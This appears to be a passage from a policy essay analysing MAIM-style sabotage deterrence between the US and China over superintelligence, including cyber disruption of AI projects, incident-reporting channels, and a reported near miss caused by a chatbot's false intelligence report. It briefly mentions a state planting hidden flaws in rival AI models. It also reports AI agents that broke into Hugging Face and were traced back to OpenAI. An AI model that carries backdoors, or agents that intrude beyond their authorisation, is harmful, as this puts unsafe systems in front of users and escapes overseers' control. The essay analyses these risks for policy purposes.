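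Tan assumes the race is already under way, so a state that waits can expect its rival to deploy. He cites an earlier model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the states can still choose whether to race and the harm from the catastrophe would outweigh the benefit of going first. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. If they are right, an American attack now could help start the race that makes restraint irrational.

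### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

The threat of more sabotage would make a rival stop only if the rival believed that the attacker could escalate and would be willing to. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The delay model requires hitting only several dozen targets, but even those strikes would amount to a major war.

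Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state has easier ways than missiles to disrupt a project, since security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. This is a fair reply to a critic who considers only missiles, but it explains less convincingly what a state would do in the final months of a race, when its rival already had the chips.

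A government would also need to be willing to start a war over computer research. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless", citing a 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and think a state might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself rapidly.

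Hendrycks and Khoja defend their view that norms will change by pointing out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may well be right, but the evidence that would convince a government to attack might arrive only when an attack could no longer cause much delay.

Abecassis doubts that the threat would be severe enough even if the rival believed it. A state that hopes to dominate the world, or fears that someone else will, may accept a delay and keep going. He expects the attacker to respond by threatening things unrelated to AI, which would be more powerful and much more dangerous. The attacker would then be moving from denial to coercion, as a limited attack requires. Critics and supporters of MAIM thus roughly agree that its lower steps may not stop a determined rival.

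Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, for instance by slowing a rival down. They want the arrangement to last only for some years, until governments have built a more reliable inspection system. This is a sensible defence of the policy, but it lowers the standard considerably, because a rival that continues more slowly has not given in to the threat.

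Abecassis also finds the plan for inspections circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to admit inspectors, but the attacker may need inspectors to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with spying, deliberately vague warnings and continuing talks, and make the limits more precise as the two sides learned more. That could work if the first estimates were good enough. Abecassis would prefer an earlier and more visible limit, on making advanced chips or on gathering large numbers of them in one place. The delay model partly supports this, since attacks on supply work best early. But a government would have to give up many useful kinds of AI to obey such a limit, and coercion has worked less often when the demand was larger.

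Mazarr's deepest objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The superpowers avoided nuclear war because each could retaliate after being attacked, so neither gained much by striking first. Under MAIM, each state instead relies on being able to strike first. He and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each government watching the other's research for a moment that nobody can define. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI and make their societies more resilient.

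Hendrycks and Khoja again blame the race rather than MAIM. They argue that rational states that don't cooperate will escalate anyway, and that a country such as Russia might start a war if it lost all hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They also object to judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, since it wasn't designed for retaliation. They are right that the race would be dangerous without any doctrine of sabotage. But Mazarr's criticism applies to any strategy that rewards whoever attacks first, including one not designed for retaliation, and a limited attack would make the problem worse by giving the rival warning of a larger one.

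Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gives a 60 percent chance that China, if it expects this, will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down if that happens. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance of all three. The figures are personal judgments, and he treats the steps as largely independent. By his estimate, the United States would probably back down after such a delay, but the overall chance is lower because China might not expect to lose its power or might not cause so long a delay. Even so, 25 percent is much higher than one would guess from reading Mazarr.

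### Better cyber defence might leave only missiles

Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. If China could still spy on American projects and disrupt them with cyberattacks, it would have less reason to bomb them. Perfect cyber defence would leave a frightened government with no option between doing nothing and firing missiles. Schlesinger complained of much the same gap in American nuclear plans.

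The drawback is that the same weak security would let other states and criminals steal powerful models. Delaney notes that a rival able to steal the leader's models might never fall far behind, which would reduce its reason to attack. But a stolen model could help the thief join the race, and a criminal group would not be part of any bargain.

It also isn't clear that a government would replace cyberattacks with missiles. Most governments that can't hack a target don't bomb it. A state that believed its survival was at stake might, but the delay model suggests that it would gain a few years at most and risk a nuclear war. It might prefer to negotiate or build up its own nuclear forces. Still, governments should be careful about closing the last alternative to missiles before they have another way to reassure each other, such as inspections.

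One kind of cyber threat might have longer-lasting effects than an interruption. According to Delaney, China could insert hidden flaws into American models, or claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust them with military work. New chips would not solve that problem. This kind of sabotage is a better threat to hold in reserve than bombing, since nobody has to die and the target can't easily calculate how long recovery would take. But it would be hard to reverse as a reward, because American officials would have little reason to believe China if it said it had removed the flaws.

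### Mistakes between two nuclear powers

If a limited cyberattack fails, both governments need to know what would count as going too far. Both would probably see bombing a data centre as different from hacking it, but there is no obvious limit short of bombing. Hackers could interrupt one training run or fifty. AI systems are also so closely tied to a modern economy and its armed forces that an attack may do more damage than the attacker intended.

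Another danger, described by Rendall and colleagues, is that a country could enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces, so both sides would expect to win. An attack on AI systems that also supported nuclear warning or command would be worse, for reasons Posen described long before such systems existed.

A near miss in 2026 shows how a false report about a secret project could lead to military action. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that American forces had prepared that spring to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East, after a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

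According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, which summarises CNN's account, an analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the evidence shortly before the operation was due to begin and called it off.

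CNN's account relies on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Biddle (2026) wrote in the Intercept article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction, but he relied on CNN's reporting, and nobody knows how China would have reacted to a boarding. Still, a state practising MAIM would have to avoid a very similar mistake, because its officials would be deciding whether to use force based on an inference about what somebody else's equipment was for. Sailors can at least check a ship's manifest and search its hold, but an American analyst, who might well ask a chatbot for help, would have much less to check when trying to work out whether a Chinese data centre had handed its research over to AI.

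### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have begun to set up a way to discuss such mistakes. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, they announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The Chinese version refers to "AI incidents" and the White House version to "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

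The channel was still being set up in mid-November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the two countries were establishing a direct link to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents, and that they also expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still called the link "proposed" on 12 November.

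Later that month Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Such a rule would also have done little to prevent the near miss with the Chinese ship, since people were involved at every stage.

A working channel could help most with accidents. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company during a test, Washington could explain that it was an accident before Beijing took it for a warning. The channel might also carry a deliberate warning, along with a demand and an offer, although neither government has said that it is meant for this. Using it that way could make it less useful for accidents, because a government that had received a threat through the channel would be slower to believe a later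 message that an intrusion was accidental.

The channel also depends on governments knowing what their companies have done. Lee and Hedlin explain in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Project Syndicate commentary, that AI companies in both countries don't currently provide the information the channel would need. The main American agency for testing AI has a budget of only $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. China's government has broad authority over its companies, but it divides responsibility for AI among several ministries and agencies and has no central body for AI safety.

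Washington could not have used such a channel to explain the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Even then, no federal law specifically required the company to tell the government.
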